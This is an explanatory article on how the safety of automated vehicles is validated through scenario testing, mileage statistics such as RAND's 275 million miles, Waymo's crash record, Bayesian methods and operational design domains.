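# Scenario-based safety validation of automated vehicles and what it shows about situations never met in testing

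## What does it mean to call a vehicle safe in situations it has not met?

Scenario-based safety validation is a way of checking whether a self-driving vehicle is safe enough for the road. Engineers describe traffic situations, run the vehicle through them in simulation, on a test track or on public roads, and use the results to argue that it will behave safely in service. Most developers also use the older approach of driving many miles and counting crashes. Both methods include a finite number of tests, and the vehicle will later meet situations that none of them contained.

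An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving while engaged, and an automated vehicle is a vehicle fitted with one. Such vehicles are no longer experimental. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that its vehicles had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. The rules require manufacturers to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

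### How the vehicle drives, and why its design does not settle what it will do

The system senses its surroundings, predicts what other road users will do, plans a path, and steers, brakes or accelerates to follow it. In Waymo's current design, a neural network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the objects around the car. A second network, trained with the help of Google's Gemini model, handles unusual scenes in which what is happening matters more than where objects are. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, but the car should probably turn round. Another component predicts how other road users will move and generates possible trajectories for the car, and separate onboard software checks those trajectories. Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems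 in similar terms, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

Many ordinary cars can also steer and brake for themselves, but their safety design relies on a person watching the road, ready to take over. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of how the car industry checks machine learning, lists the loss of this human backup among the main obstacles to applying existing safety standards to autonomous vehicles. Without a driver who might still brake, a car's failure to detect a pedestrian can be enough to cause a collision.

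Removing the human driver also changes what counts as evidence. Waymo holds that no amount of simulation, manual driving or driving with a test driver aboard can reproduce the range of situations its vehicles meet when driving fully autonomously. Waymo benefits from this argument because it has more driverless miles than most companies. The reasoning is still sound, though limited, because when a supervisor takes over early, no one can observe what the car would have done next.

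Sensing is the hardest part to check in advance. With conventional software, an engineer can write down what a component must do for every input and compare the code with that specification. ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, assumes that such a specification exists, but nobody has one for detecting pedestrians. As *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains, rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", so developers train a network on examples instead. The training set is a finite sample of the potentially infinite inputs that a specification would cover. Engineers therefore cannot tell from the design documents whether the network will detect a child in a dinosaur costume, half hidden by a wheelie bin at dusk. According to *Certified Control* (2021), engineers use machine learning for perception precisely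 because nobody can concisely state the required relation between input and output.

### A child behind a parked van

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van into the path of an automated vehicle. This is a scenario, a description of how a traffic situation unfolds over time, including the road, the other road users and what they do. It has many versions, because the car may be travelling at 20 km/h or 50, the child may walk or run, the gap between the van and the car's path may be one metre or three, and the light may be good or bad. Engineers describe scenarios at four levels of detail, and they can run a scenario as a test only at the most detailed level, where every value is fixed.

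Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, runs a very similar test on the automatic brakes of ordinary cars. Under its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a child-sized dummy emerges at 5 km/h from behind parked vehicles while the car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h, in steps of 10. The laboratory runs the test by day and by night, and times the dummy so that an unbraked car would hit it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way across the car's front. This gives up to 36 combinations. The manufacturer predicts the results, and the laboratory normally checks ten combinations at random, five by day and five by night.

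The test is sensible, but its grid does not include a car at 37 km/h or a child running at 9 km/h. Concluding from ten runs that the car is safe around children who emerge from behind vans requires an assumption that goes beyond the test results.

The scenario also happened in real traffic on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car with nobody supervising it struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, recorded minor injuries when it opened its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

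Whether that was a failure depends on which part of the event we judge. Waymo starts its comparison when the child comes into view and takes the car's approach speed as given. NHTSA is asking whether the car was appropriately cautious in the seconds before, so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children and double-parked vehicles around. A car can brake faster than any human and still have been going too fast. So a safety claim has to state what counts as a failure before anyone can test it.

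### Three different claims

Even with that fixed, "the car is safe when a child steps out" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may give little support to another.

If "safe" means safe in every possible situation, no moving car is safe. A car at 30 km/h covers about 8 metres a second, and under hard braking (8 metres per second squared) it needs a little over 4 metres to stop, even if the brakes act instantly. If a child appears 3 metres ahead, the car will hit the child, however good the software. Tests cannot establish even the weaker claim that the car avoids every collision it could have avoided, because an untested situation always remains. That would take a proof based on a mathematical model of the road, the sensors and the people, and the proof would cover only the situations included in the model.

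The narrower claim is that the car is safe in every situation of a described set. For example, the claim might be that in daylight on a dry road, the car stops in time from any speed up to 40 km/h for any child who appears at least 12 metres ahead and moves at up to 10 km/h. A single counterexample refutes this. Supporting it takes either a proof over the whole set or tests together with a reason to believe that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. There is good reason to believe this about the brakes, because stopping distance grows smoothly with speed, and a car that stops comfortably from 30 and from 40 km/h will stop from 35. The reason is much weaker for a learned detector, because a small change in the image can make it miss something it would otherwise detect.

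*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that an automated search for counterexamples can show that a safety property fails, but finding none does not guarantee that the property holds. The paper proposes proving properties of the whole system from models of its conventional parts, under stated assumptions about what the neural network gets right. Somebody must then show that the network meets those assumptions on the street. Even a perfect proof would not cover the child on a scooter doing 15 km/h, who is outside the set.

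The remaining claim is about frequency: failures are rarer than a stated rate when situations arise as they do in real use. A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, such as a mile or an hour of driving. To estimate one, a tester needs to know or reproduce the operational profile, which is the probability with which each situation occurs in real use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give the version that suits scenarios. Divide everything the vehicle can meet into types of scenario. If type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of real driving, and the vehicle fails in a fraction *θᵢ* of the cases of that type, then the probability of failure in a randomly drawn scenario is

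θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ

Suppose that children stepping out from behind vans make up one in a million of the situations a car meets, and that the car fails in one in ten of them. This type then adds one in ten million to θ. (Both figures are invented. Good values for the shares are hard to come by, and they shift with every new road and set of roadworks.)

Testers can only estimate θ from a sample, so the claim also needs a confidence level. In an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, testers draw 500 scenarios at random from real use and record 17 near misses, or 3.4%. Another 500 would give a somewhat different figure. The usual formula puts the 95% confidence interval at about 1.8% to 5.0%. The 95% means that if testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in every 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. Near misses at this frequency are easy to count, but fatal crashes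 are so rare that the same approach would require millions or billions of miles.

A vehicle can satisfy the claim about frequency and fail the claim about a described set of situations. It could hit every child who steps out from behind a van at dusk and still have a very low overall crash rate, if children rarely do so. Conversely, a car proven safe in dry daylight could have a high overall crash rate if it spends half its time in the rain. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) calls the risk in a single scenario microscopic risk and the average risk that a technology imposes on society macroscopic risk.

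Regulators mostly describe safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which is close to the claim about frequency but not quite the same. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found this notion in both the UN regulation on automated lane keeping and the EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles, with human driving as the baseline. It also found it unclear how developers should handle anything beyond net accident statistics. In the Santa Monica investigation, for example, NHTSA would not be able to tell from a low fleet-wide crash rate whether 17 mph was too fast on that street that morning.

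### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate a rate

Software engineers have long distinguished testing to find faults from testing to estimate a failure rate. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) credits the names "debug testing" and "operational testing" to Frankl and colleagues, who compared the two in the 1990s. In debug testing, the tester picks the cases most likely to break the system, so that engineers can repair what breaks. In operational testing, the tester draws cases from the operational profile, and most of them are routine. The same car on the same track can be used for either, but the share of scenarios it fails in debug testing does not estimate its failure rate in service. If a car fails 30 of 100 scenarios chosen for their difficulty, that does not mean it has a 30% failure rate in service, and passing all 100 does not mean the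 rate is zero.

The number of faults repaired does not measure the gain in safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, who found that over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) calculates that removing 100 of those faults lowers the failure rate by only 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

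Random driving is sometimes a better use of a test budget than scenarios picked by a tester, but not always. Zhao and colleagues compare the two in a simple model, where a vehicle has a single fault that causes a failure with probability q in a random real-world scenario. The chance that t random tests all miss the fault is (1 − q)ᵗ. If a tester picks scenarios that each expose the fault with probability d, the chance is (1 − d)ᵗ. Picked scenarios are therefore more likely to reveal the fault exactly when d is larger than q. If q is one in 100,000, then 10,000 random tests miss the fault about 90% of the time. If d is one in 1,000, the chance that 10,000 picked scenarios miss it is about one in 22,000.

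But the tester has to guess well how to divide the tests among scenarios. Suppose the fault affects only one type of scenario and the tester divides the tests equally among 1,000 types. If that type makes up much less than a thousandth of real driving, as a child behind a van surely does, the equal split finds the fault sooner than random driving. If the fault lies in something as common as pulling away from traffic lights, nearly all of the tests in the equal split are of scenarios that can't reveal it. The model also assumes that every repair works and introduces no new fault, which makes both methods look better than they would in practice.

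### Residual risk and the safety case

Repairs leave residual risk, which ISO 26262 defines as the "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures". The size of this risk can't be read from a long list of passed scenarios. Zhao and colleagues stress that this holds even for a test programme that has covered 100% of its scenarios by some measure, because coverage is based on which situations the testers tried, not on how often each one occurs. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to estimate the risk by multiplying each scenario's frequency, within the conditions for which the system is designed, by the probability of a crash and the severity of the injuries, then adding up the products. Scenario tests can supply the crash probabilities, but the frequencies have to come from data on real traffic.

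Developers combine all this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UN rules of 2026 are based on safety cases, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). For the child and the van, a safety case might combine track tests at a few speeds, simulations of the speeds in between, reasons to trust the simulator, a count of how often children step out on the relevant streets, and a rule that slows the car near schools. Developers write these down largely so that sceptics can challenge each one separately.

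*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) singles out the difficulty of arguing at design time that the residual risk will be reasonable once the vehicles are in service. Some of the data this argument needs, such as how other people behave around a car with nobody at the wheel, are hard to obtain until such cars are on the road. The UN rules therefore require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform after release.

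## How many miles of driving would show that fatal failures are rare?

The most direct way to learn a failure rate is to drive in real traffic and count the failures. For fatal crashes this takes an enormous distance, because human drivers, the usual benchmark, cause so few per mile. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show that they do no worse. People in the field have cited this figure ever since as the reason test driving alone cannot establish safety before release. Waymo's vehicles have now driven about that far with nobody at the wheel.

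### From 1.09 deaths to 275 million miles

Call the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile F. The probability of getting through a mile without one is R = 1 − F, and if the miles are independent of each other, the probability of getting through n of them is Rⁿ. Now suppose a car is exactly as dangerous as the human benchmark, and n is so large that this car would complete the distance without a death only 5% of the time. A tester who then sees n miles without a death can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the benchmark. In general, the confidence C is

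C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, R is 0.9999999891. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 (about −3.00) by the logarithm of R (about −0.0000000109) gives 275 million miles. Dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same result. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

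This distance is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver has only a 5% chance of covering it without a death. Even a car ten times safer would fail to do so about one time in four, since it would still cause an average of 0.3 deaths over that distance. If one death occurs, the test can continue, but the required distance rises to about 435 million miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula for tests with failures.

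Measuring the fatality rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. If testers count x deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x of the estimated rate. A margin of 20% requires data on (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths would be expected in 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would take 400 years to drive.

Suppose next that the cars really are 20% safer than people, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, and the developer wants to prove it. If λ is the cars' rate and H the human rate, the distance is

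n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ))²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ depends on how sure the developer wants to be that the test will detect a real improvement. Setting z₂ to zero gives about 5 billion miles, but a fleet that is really 20% safer would then have only an even chance of showing a significant result. For an 80% chance, z₂ is 0.842 and the distance is 11 billion miles, a little over 500 years. The distance grows as the cars' safety gets closer to that of human drivers, and detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

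More frequent events need far less driving, as Kalra and Paddock's other results show.

| Miles needed to… | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| estimate this rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show a 20% improvement on it (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

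### The same argument in aviation

Strigini (2021), a software reliability researcher, called the RAND result "not news", with some justification, since aviation had faced the same problem more than twenty years earlier. Regulators wanted catastrophic system failures to be so unlikely that none would occur in the whole life of an aircraft type, and engineers translated this into a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Three divided by that rate is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation.

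In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli found that standard statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing. They found the same problem with models that extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers remove bugs. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining testing with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, raises the level of safety that engineers can demonstrate, but not nearly enough.

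According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Western aviation regulators accept evidence that the developer followed demanding practices and don't ask for a statistical demonstration for design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks, including statistical testing, though usually for systems with less extreme targets. Car makers would find it hard to copy aviation, because many of its practices check software against a specification, and a learned perception system has none.

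### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula holds only if every mile has the same small chance of failure, regardless of the outcomes of other miles. The software and the roads therefore cannot change during the test.

Real test programmes break all of these conditions to some degree. Developers update the software during testing, traffic and weather vary with the season, and a company that does well in one city moves to the next. Miles driven in similar conditions also tend to have similar outcomes, because a car that misreads a junction once may misread it every time it passes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) models an assessor who has some doubt that the trials are independent. In this model, the confidence that the assessor can guarantee rises at first as failure-free trials accumulate,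 but later falls towards zero. An unreliable system would also produce a very long failure-free run if conditions happened to stay easy.

The human fatality rate used as the benchmark also changes over time. In the United States, it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. Kalra and Paddock treat the rate as fixed and exactly known, and note that dropping this assumption would raise their mileage estimates further.

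### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It says its cars had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death over that distance than average human drivers would have had in the same places, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. The rates for each city also imply three crashes, with one in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere.

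Three crashes are too few to give a precise percentage. A count of three would be unsurprising if the true average over that distance were anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Compared with the 58 crashes expected, that range means a reduction of 85% to 99%. The reduction is therefore clearly large, unless the benchmark is badly wrong.

The evidence on less severe crashes is stronger. Waymo's figures imply about 183 crashes with any reported injury, against 1,024 expected, and about 80 in which an airbag went off, against 437 expected. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, against 404 in the benchmark, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, against 169. These counts include all crashes regardless of fault, so some are cases in which another driver hit a Waymo car.

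Waymo produced these numbers about its own product, although the underlying crash reports go to NHTSA and anyone can download the data. David Zuby, chief research officer of the US-based Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, welcomed this openness in a statement published by Waymo. He expected it to support independent research and hoped other companies would follow. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, quoted in a safety update by Waymo (2026), thought the consistency of the results across cities supported the conclusions.

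### Is the comparison with human drivers fair?

People don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo must report even minor contact. Waymo therefore raises the injury benchmark for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would drop from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% fewer. The benchmark for serious injuries is not adjusted this way.

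Another objection is that the "average human driver" includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, and perhaps a robotaxi should have to be safer than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Insurance claims provide a partial comparison with newer cars. In a study of 25 million Waymo miles, which Waymo cites as a follow-up to its work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human-driven cars in general and 90% lower than for those of model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference.

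Waymo's human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so the company weights the human figures by where its cars drive. It can't do the same for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. The comparison also leaves out motorways, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow.

Some of Waymo's cars carry nobody, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. A stronger objection is that Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police statistics for human drivers don't count untouched cars either. If a robotaxi stops in an awkward place and a driver swerves round it into a lamp post, that crash is missing from the total. This exclusion would hide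 a real harm if robotaxis stop awkwardly more often than people do.

Only a very large error would overturn the main result. Even if the benchmark for serious crashes were twice as high as it should be, Waymo would have had 3 such crashes, compared with an expected 29.

### Why 271 million miles does not settle the question of deaths

Waymo states that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it does not report fatal crashes separately. But the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven to June 2026 are within 2% of RAND's 275 million, and at more than 4 million miles a week, the cars must have passed that figure in early July. At the RAND benchmark rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance to June. If there had been no deaths in Waymo's driving, the formula would give 94.8% confidence that its rate is lower.

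That calculation needs a count of deaths. Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category includes fatal crashes, so at most three of the crashes in it were fatal, but the total does not show how many. One death would lower the confidence from 95% to 79%, two would lower it to 57%, and three to 34%. Getting the count therefore requires checking every fatal crash that involved a Waymo vehicle, including those another driver caused, because the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault. Waymo's category is not quite enough for this, because it leaves out crashes without contact and marks a case as unknown until the police report arrives.

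The units don't match either, because Kalra and Paddock count people killed while Waymo counts vehicles in crashes. In 2022 US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing one company's crashed vehicles with a national rate of crashes or deaths therefore gives the wrong answer. The RAND benchmark is also an average over the whole country, including motorways, country roads, lorries and motorcycles, whereas Waymo's miles come mostly from city streets. Waymo advises against using a national average.

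The 271 million miles also come from many software releases, running on more than one generation of hardware. Waymo had reported about 220 million miles up to the end of March, so it drove nearly a fifth of the total in the following three months. Waymo defends pooling these miles by arguing that splitting them weakens the statistics, that recent miles dominate the total anyway, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' systems when they study features such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable if the question is whether the service has so far been safer than human driving. Whether the release now on the road is safe is a separate question, for which Waymo relies on its safety case. At 4 million miles a week, collecting 275 million miles on a single unchanged release would take about 16 months.

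The low injury rate is encouraging, but it can't replace the missing evidence on deaths. Waymo also says that its cars avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But inferring the death rate from the injury rate assumes that the ratio of deaths to injuries is about the same as for human drivers. A machine could have few minor crashes but also a rare, severe failure of a kind that people don't have, and the injury figures don't rule this out.

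### Adding what the engineers already knew

The RAND calculation uses no evidence from before a car drives on public roads, although by then its developers have simulated it and tested it on a track, and may have verified parts of it mathematically. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for including this earlier evidence without overstating it.

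In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate (the prior) and revises it as results come in. "95% confidence" then means a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, whereas in the RAND calculation it means that a car with a failure rate at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of passing. The usual difficulty is choosing the prior. Nobody can justify a complete probability curve for the death rate of a new car, and with few or no deaths in the data, the result depends largely on the curve's shape.

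Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. The assessor might state only 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal, a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

When nobody has died, the worst case is simple. With probability θ the car only just meets its goal ε, and with probability 1 − θ it is only just worse than the limit p that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is below the limit is at least

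θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car is good (θ = 90%), the odds that it is good are 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence means raising the odds to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the odds are 1 to 9 and must rise by a factor of 171. That takes 476 million miles without a death, well above the RAND figure. The two methods require about the same distance when the prior confidence is around 50%.

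The assessor can claim this reduction in test miles only by justifying the prior belief behind it. Ninety per cent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a very strong belief to hold before road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety monitors, which can stop the car and which engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how often similar systems with similar checks turned out to be sound. That history is short for driving systems built on machine learning. Bishop and colleagues add that dangerous traffic situations can be too subtle for a simple monitor to recognise.

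By the same method, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under what is now the most pessimistic prior, a good car would be almost perfect, limited only by things like a tyre bursting. Such a car would almost never have a fatal crash, so the death is strong evidence that the car is a bad one.

### What a software update does to the evidence

Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim above, and the company replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, all of A's miles count for B, and B needs no more driving. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is 80% sure, B needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed with no earlier version's miles to count.

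That last figure looks absurd, and Zhao and colleagues discuss the reason for it. The assessor started with a strong belief that version A met its design goal, but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. A's good record cannot remove the doubt about B, because the update could have broken something even if A is excellent. Past a certain point, more miles on A even increase the distance that B has to drive, because the better A looks, the more of the remaining doubt falls on the possibility that B is worse.

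Moving to a new city or into a new season raises the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a car with unchanged software goes from winter driving, where 14% of scenarios are difficult, to summer driving, where 9% are. Although the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and beyond a certain number, extra winter driving adds almost nothing. The paper leaves software updates to future work. They are harder to assess because an engineer can measure how much it rains but has no comparable measurement of what retraining did to a neural network.

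Companies therefore have good reason to work on showing that an update does no harm, for instance by running the old and new versions through the same scenarios. In this example, raising the assessor's confidence from 80% to 99% would reduce the driving needed by 150 million miles.

### Letting a small fleet justify a larger one

Most developers start with a few cars and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and ask how much confidence each period without a mishap justifies. They replace the claim about a failure rate with a more modest one, that no mishap will happen over a stated amount of future driving. That can be enough to justify letting a fleet run for another year.

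In the simplest version, the assessor has some prior confidence that the system contains no fault that could cause a mishap. For the remaining probability, the method again looks for the worst case. A fault that causes mishaps often would probably have caused one already, and one that causes them very rarely is unlikely to cause one soon, so the worst case lies in between. With 92% prior confidence, past driving without a mishap supports 95% confidence that about five times as much future driving will also be free of mishaps. The worst fault in this case causes a mishap roughly once in three times the distance driven so far.

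For a fleet of constant size, two months without mishaps then support confidence in the next ten. A growing fleet covers the same distance sooner, so the period is shorter. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the total distance increases with the square of time, and a year without mishaps supports confidence in only about another year and a half. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then starts adding ten a month. The period it can be confident about drops to ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year, the period never falls below 15.4 months. A regulator could use calculations like these to decide how fast a company may expand.

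The method suits a small fleet with a well-defined job, such as trucks in a mine. It suits robotaxis less well, because such complex software cannot realistically be expected to be free of dangerous faults. For the early days, Bishop and colleagues suggest an approximation that starts from 80% confidence that the car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. But the approximation holds only for about the first million kilometres, which Waymo's fleet now covers in a couple of days. The model also assumes that the software doesn't change, and a single mishap reduces the confidence to zero. Even a car that meets the target of one accident per 100 million kilometres has about a 10% chance of an accident in the first 10 million.

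*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the abstract of a talk on safety-critical testing, argues that using uneventful test miles to justify further testing exposes other road users to undue risk, even when the developer thinks the system is "probably perfect". It says phased releases of software updates have the same flaw, and proposes building up the safety case step by step instead of the mileage. The objection has force because the first stage of testing relies almost wholly on prior confidence in the system, and the developer supplies most of the evidence for that confidence. If that confidence should be 50% rather than 92%, pedestrians near the first cars face the added risk. However, a safety case for a system that learns from data will also need road evidence at some point, and Bishop and colleagues at least quantify the risk of collecting it.

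### When the failure log leaves out the type of failure

All of these methods depend on what the company records when something goes wrong. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper considers a monitor that watches the driving software and decides, many times a journey, whether to step in. The monitor can fail by stepping in unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. Some logs record which kind of failure happened, while others record only that there was one.

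The type of log makes no difference until the first failure, after which it can matter enormously. In one of their cases, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. If the type of failure is recorded and the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each of the two types, restoring 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion more correct decisions. An analysis that ignores the type gives a number roughly a thousand times smaller. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate only for the two types together, no number of further correct decisions is enough.

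The reason resembles what happens after a death in the mileage calculation. A good monitor might almost never miss a danger but occasionally raise a false alarm, so a missed danger in the log is strong evidence that the monitor is not of this kind. If the log records only "a failure", the monitor could still plausibly be a good one, and the assessor ends up too confident even with the most pessimistic prior available. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor whose log doesn't distinguish failure types repeat the calculation for every possible mix of them and keep the lowest result. Their figures are for single decisions by one component, and they have not yet worked out how to convert these into crashes per mile. The results also apply only between significant software updates.

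## How does an operational design domain limit what has to be tested?

A developer who cannot drive enough miles to cover every situation can instead limit the situations the vehicle will meet. A shuttle that circles one sunny campus at walking pace will never join a motorway or drive through snow, so nobody has to test it in those conditions. A driving system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions it is designed for. The developer claims that the system is safe in those conditions and makes no claim about any others.

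The usual definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. A domain can limit a vehicle to certain weather, places and times of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. One example in the standard is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Another is a lorry that collects parts from a seaport by day and takes them along a fixed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

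J3016 also defines the levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. A Level 3 system does all the driving within its domain but needs a person ready to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, must be able to stop safely without that person. Only a Level 5 system has no restricted domain, meaning it could drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could.

A narrow domain can make the engineering far easier. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses with barriers that keep everyone else out. SAE International considers these shuttles easier to build than a Level 3 car that has to handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather.

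Developers assign a vehicle's level of automation based on what they intended to build, and SAE International accepts that no complete set of tests could verify it. The operational design domain is also a statement of intent. A developer who writes "city streets in rain" has defined the conditions the safety case must cover, but still has to show that the vehicle is safe in them.

### How developers write a domain down

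ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), is the international standard for describing operational design domains. It followed a British specification, Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), which BSI, the British standards body, has since turned into a guide to the international standard. Both the original specification and the ISO standard sort conditions into scenery (things that stay in place), the environment, and moving objects.

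A real operational design domain can be much shorter than the standard's lists. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved the current domain for Waymo's robotaxis on 21 November 2025, and Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets it out for the state's public utilities regulator.

| | Examples from ISO's lists | Waymo's domain in California |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road types, slopes, curves, lane markings, signs, surfaces, junctions, school zones | All road types, car parks and driveways, at all speed limits, within mapped areas of the state |
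| Environment | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light, connectivity | All rain and fog, day and night, but no driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road |
| Moving objects | Other road users, the vehicle itself | No restriction stated |

Under ISO's rules, a general term includes every more specific condition it covers, so "rain" includes cloudbursts. A developer whose system can handle only light rain must state a limit, such as 2.5 mm an hour. A named zone includes everything inside it that the developer hasn't excluded. Conditions can also depend on each other, so a car might be allowed to drive at 70 km/h on dry days but only 40 km/h in rain.

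Restricting the domain greatly reduces testing for a system with a narrow domain, but much less for a robotaxi that is supposed to go almost anywhere in a city. ISO lists eight types of drivable area, four states of lane marking (clear, blurred, temporary or none), three kinds of slope, and straight or curved roads, which together give 192 combinations. Adding five grades of rain and three of light (both numbers invented) brings the rough total to 2,880. A system that drives only on motorways with clear markings, in dry daylight, faces six of these. Waymo's domain excludes none of them, because its only weather restriction is on snow and ice.

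### What happens at the edge

Suppose a car may drive only in light rain, and the rain gets heavier. The car has to detect the change, so ISO requires that it be able to compare the conditions around it with the defined domain. It should also predict, early enough to respond, that it is about to leave that domain, because at 110 km/h a car covers about 300 metres in ten seconds.

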